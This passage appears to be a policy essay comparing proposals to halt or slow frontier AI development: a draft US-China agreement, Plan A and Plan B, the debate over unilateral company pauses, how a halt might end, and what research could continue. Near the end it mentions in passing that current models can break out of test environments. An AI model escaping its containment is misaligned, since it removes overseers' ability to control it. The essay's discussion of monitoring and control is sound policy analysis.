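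These threats might deter a small country. North Korea left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and built weapons despite sanctions, but it did not face an air strike. Neither America nor China could safely bomb the other, so the agreement would hold between them only as long as both governments preferred it to a race.

Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause alone might gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. An agreement between the two countries that ignored everyone else might gain a couple of years. They admit that neither government was worried enough in mid-2025 to sign one. Their terms meet one Chinese complaint about Amodei's plan, since China would have the same veto as America and would lose nothing relative to it. Those equal terms would also make the agreement hard to sell in Washington, because America would give up its lead. In September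 2026, the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* noted that concern about catastrophe had put AI at the top of the agenda for the two presidents' next meeting. That was still far from a treaty, especially since Trump had just called such concern a hoax.

Dean Ball's worry about a world enforcer also applies here. The commentary acknowledges that governments could abuse the power to monitor data centres and track researchers, but argues that the present race may leave between one and ten people in control of a superintelligence, which would be worse. The draft does not give anyone a laboratory for building a superintelligence, so at first it avoids the official monopoly that Ball fears most. However, its possible conditions for lifting the halt include a globally monitored project to develop AI cautiously, and it does not specify who would run that project.

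### Plan A and Plan B

The AI Futures Project wants AI development to continue, but very slowly. In *AI 2040*, Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) describe how America and China might push back the arrival of superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. They call this Plan A and present it as a recommendation, not a prediction.

In the scenario, the two countries make a deal in 2029. All AI research becomes public, and dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders. The AI Futures Project calls this balance "mutually assured compute destruction", after the nuclear doctrine, because a country that raced ahead would risk losing its AI chips. According to Rodriguez and Cox, the countries use the extra decade to solve alignment, spread the technology's power widely and keep the process reversible. The economy still grows very fast. The plan slows AI development rather than halting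 it, although Lifland, who co-wrote the plan, wants a pause first while the two governments negotiate.

Plan A and the draft agreement handle knowledge in opposite ways. Scher and colleagues would try to prevent dangerous algorithms from being discovered or, failing that, from spreading. Plan A would publish everything, so that each country can see what the others are doing and no small group can gain control. This addresses the fear of concentrated power better than the draft agreement does, but it is less effective against secret projects because a hidden team could read the published research too. To reduce that problem, Plan A would rely where possible on more chips rather than better algorithms, which spies could copy.

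Which plan is better depends mostly on how long alignment will take. If careful researchers need ten years, Plan A gives them enough time and lets people enjoy much of the benefit in the meantime. If they need 30, Plan A leads to superintelligence 20 years too early unless the countries agree to wait. Lifland treats both plans as acceptable results of a negotiation, and calls the draft agreement Plan S.

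The AI Futures Project argues that most AI policies prove unworkable when somebody tries to write a detailed story in which they succeed. It deserves credit for writing such a story about its own policy, but the story shows only that success is conceivable. The governments in it act just in time, and the group doesn't expect real governments to.

Lifland would accept Plan B as a fallback from a halt if China refused a treaty. Under Plan B, development would resume slowly, alongside efforts to slow China down. If America's lead is about six months, the slower pace alone wouldn't gain much time, so most of the benefit would have to come from hindering China. That is risky, because a government that expects sabotage has reason to hide its data centres. On the other hand, Chinese leaders who knew about Plan B might find a treaty more attractive.

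### The dispute over unilateral pauses

In the autumn of 2026, people who would all welcome a worldwide pause argued about whether one company should stop alone. Scott Alexander had coined the name SURA, for "stop unilaterally, raise awareness", to attack the idea. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes his definition in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*. Under that definition, worried employees should also quit, whether they work on capabilities or safety, and a worried country should ban or restrict AI progress even if others carry on.

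Alexander's case, as Mowshowitz summarises it, goes roughly like this:

1. A global pause is the best outcome, but it probably won't happen.
2. Many of the futures in which humanity survives are therefore ones in which companies made AI safe in the middle of a race.
3. Those futures are likelier if the leading companies, and their staff, care about alignment.
4. If such companies stop and such people quit, less careful ones take the lead.
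5. SURA therefore sacrifices the fallback for a slightly better chance of a pause, and may not improve even that.

The case for SURA depends on the odds of surviving a race, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a global pause, and humanity survives with probability 90% if it happens. In a race, the chance of survival is 50% if careful companies lead and 40% if they have quit. Without SURA, the overall chance of survival is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 54%. To match that, SURA would have to raise the chance of a pause from 10% to 28%, which is a large increase to expect from some resignations. But if the chance of surviving a race is only 10% with careful companies leading and 8% without them, SURA only has to raise the chance of a pause to a little over 12%. Someone with Yudkowsky's opinion of alignment research can therefore reasonably favour SURA, and someone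 with MacAskill's can reasonably oppose it.

Mowshowitz accepts that people should prepare for both futures and considers this Alexander's strongest point, but he disputes the fourth and fifth steps. He thinks most actions people actually take help both efforts, though unequally, and that reasonable forms of SURA probably improve even the fallback, though he isn't sure. He also denies that each person must divide their efforts the way the whole world should, so a campaigner can work only for a pause while an engineer works only on alignment.

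Recent events support Mowshowitz's view of resignations. Jacob Coxon's departure from Anthropic drew an enormous audience, and within days the company's chief executive was calling for a slowdown. The break-in at Hugging Face had also happened by then, so nobody can say how much the resignation contributed. But Anthropic is unlikely to have lost much of its lead, or of its concern for safety, because one junior researcher left.

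Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, sides with Alexander. He argues that companies reduce risk through measures that take time and money, such as monitoring more closely or delaying when something looks dangerous, and that only a company with a lead can take them without falling behind. If the leaders paused now, he says, the others would catch up and everyone would take more risks. The AI company Mechanize sponsored the post, though Decker says his views are independent. His argument works only if leaders use their lead for safety, and so far they have mostly used it to build the next model.

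Irving complains that Alexander attacked the weakest version of a unilateral pause. In the version Irving prefers, a frontier company announces that it has stopped its large training runs, and perhaps its smaller capabilities experiments. It first defines the pause to suit its own teams, then tightens the definition with other companies and governments. Researchers move to alignment or products instead of losing their jobs. If the pause doesn't lead others to stop, the company resumes training.

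A company that is six months ahead and waits two months in vain still has a lead of roughly four months, which answers most of the objection about rivals catching up. Irving also disputes the common belief that companies will more readily promise "we will stop if the others do". To keep that promise, a company must judge from ambiguous evidence what its rivals would do. Companies seldom act on such evidence, and a pause that has already started is much easier to see.

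But Irving's company faces a similar difficulty later, when it has to decide whether its rivals have paused too. Rivals could announce a pause and keep training in private, or wait for the company to give up. A commenter on *AI pause will likely backfire*, an essay against pauses, objected that a unilateral halt isn't credible without assurances and helps the least responsible developers most. Outside evaluators with the access METR now has at Anthropic could provide some assurance, if rivals admit them too.

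Vitalik Buterin objects to Alexander's fallback on moral grounds. He thinks people should act in ways that would make the world better if everyone did the same. Racing because one is the good side fails this test, since every side believes it is the good one, and Chinese developers can reason the same way. *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes a reply in which Alexander repeats that he would rather have a mutual pause and accepts that the careful companies might fail to arrange a pause even among themselves.

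That answer makes his position much less warlike than Buterin suggests. It also shows how much he depends on the companies' willingness to stop. Irving would test that willingness now, when a failed attempt would mean losing a couple of months, while Alexander would find out at the last moment.

### How a halt would end

A badly designed halt could make the final stage of AI development faster. Suppose companies stop large training runs for three years but keep improving their algorithms, which become three times as efficient each year. When the halt ends, a training run of the old size is as effective as one with 27 times the computing power would have been before. Developers then jump to more capable systems without having studied any in between. According to another comment on *AI pause will likely backfire*, powerful AI would arrive later, but the critical period just before it would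 be shorter. This is a serious drawback because researchers may learn the most about dangerous systems from the ones that come just before them.

The objection applies strongly to halts that cover only training, including the milder form of Irving's halt. It applies less to the draft agreement, which also restricts research and chip design and lets the council limit how many AI chips factories make each year. Plan A largely avoids the problem because it never stops for long. A six-month halt would do little harm of this kind, since algorithms would improve by a factor of about 1.7, but it would also do little good.

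Other critics fear that a halt would never end. Their fear has some basis in the draft, which has no expiry date and can be relaxed only if every council member agrees, so China or America alone could keep the halt in force. A country couldn't escape by leaving, because it would have to surrender its chips first. If superintelligence could one day be safe, a permanent ban would deprive future generations of the cures and wealth it might have brought.

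The secrecy rules of 1946 are still in force after 80 years. America and the Soviet Union also meant their 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles to last indefinitely, but America left in 2019, accusing Russia of cheating. Restrictions that a state imposes on its own citizens seem to outlast those that rivals impose on each other. If so, the limits on research are the part of a halt most likely to last too long, and the agreement between governments is most likely to collapse too soon.

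The draft's review conference, held every three years, could recommend changes but not impose them. It would be safer for the limits on research to expire unless the council renewed them. Either country could then end the limits by refusing to renew them, which would make the halt easier to leave but also easier to break. People who put the risk at 5% might insist on this arrangement, even though people who put it at 90% would hate it. Either way, a government can reverse a halt that has lasted too long, but not an extinction.

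### Research during a halt

Pessimists would let some AI research continue. Scher and colleagues want governments to fund evaluations of existing models, safety research, and chips that can report what they are doing without revealing their owners' secrets. Most of the work that the Singapore Consensus classes as risk assessment, control or societal resilience would continue, and some of it would grow. Inspectors would need many of the monitoring tools called for in the Consensus.

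Under the draft, researchers could still study how an existing model works internally and retrain it on a modest scale. The limit of 10²³ operations is about 73 days' work for 16 chips on the draft's assumptions. Research on making general-purpose training more efficient would be illegal. Many projects would be hard to classify, because a method that makes a model follow instructions better also makes it more useful. *AI pause will likely backfire* gives this as a reason to expect that a pause would stop alignment research too. The essay compares a pause to the years before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, when researchers had no general system to study and spent their time on theory, philosophical argument and toy experiments.

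A halt now would be much more productive, because researchers would keep models that can prove difficult theorems and break out of test environments. They could probably work on those for years. The problem would come when deciding whether to lift the halt. Pessimists doubt that lessons from weak systems hold for strong ones, but the draft's possible conditions for lifting the halt include a years-long record of solving alignment problems. Researchers who may not train stronger models could build that record only on weaker ones. Plan A avoids this problem by letting models improve in small steps. Scher and colleagues would have to either allow some such steps under inspection or accept a proof of safety that nobody has tested.
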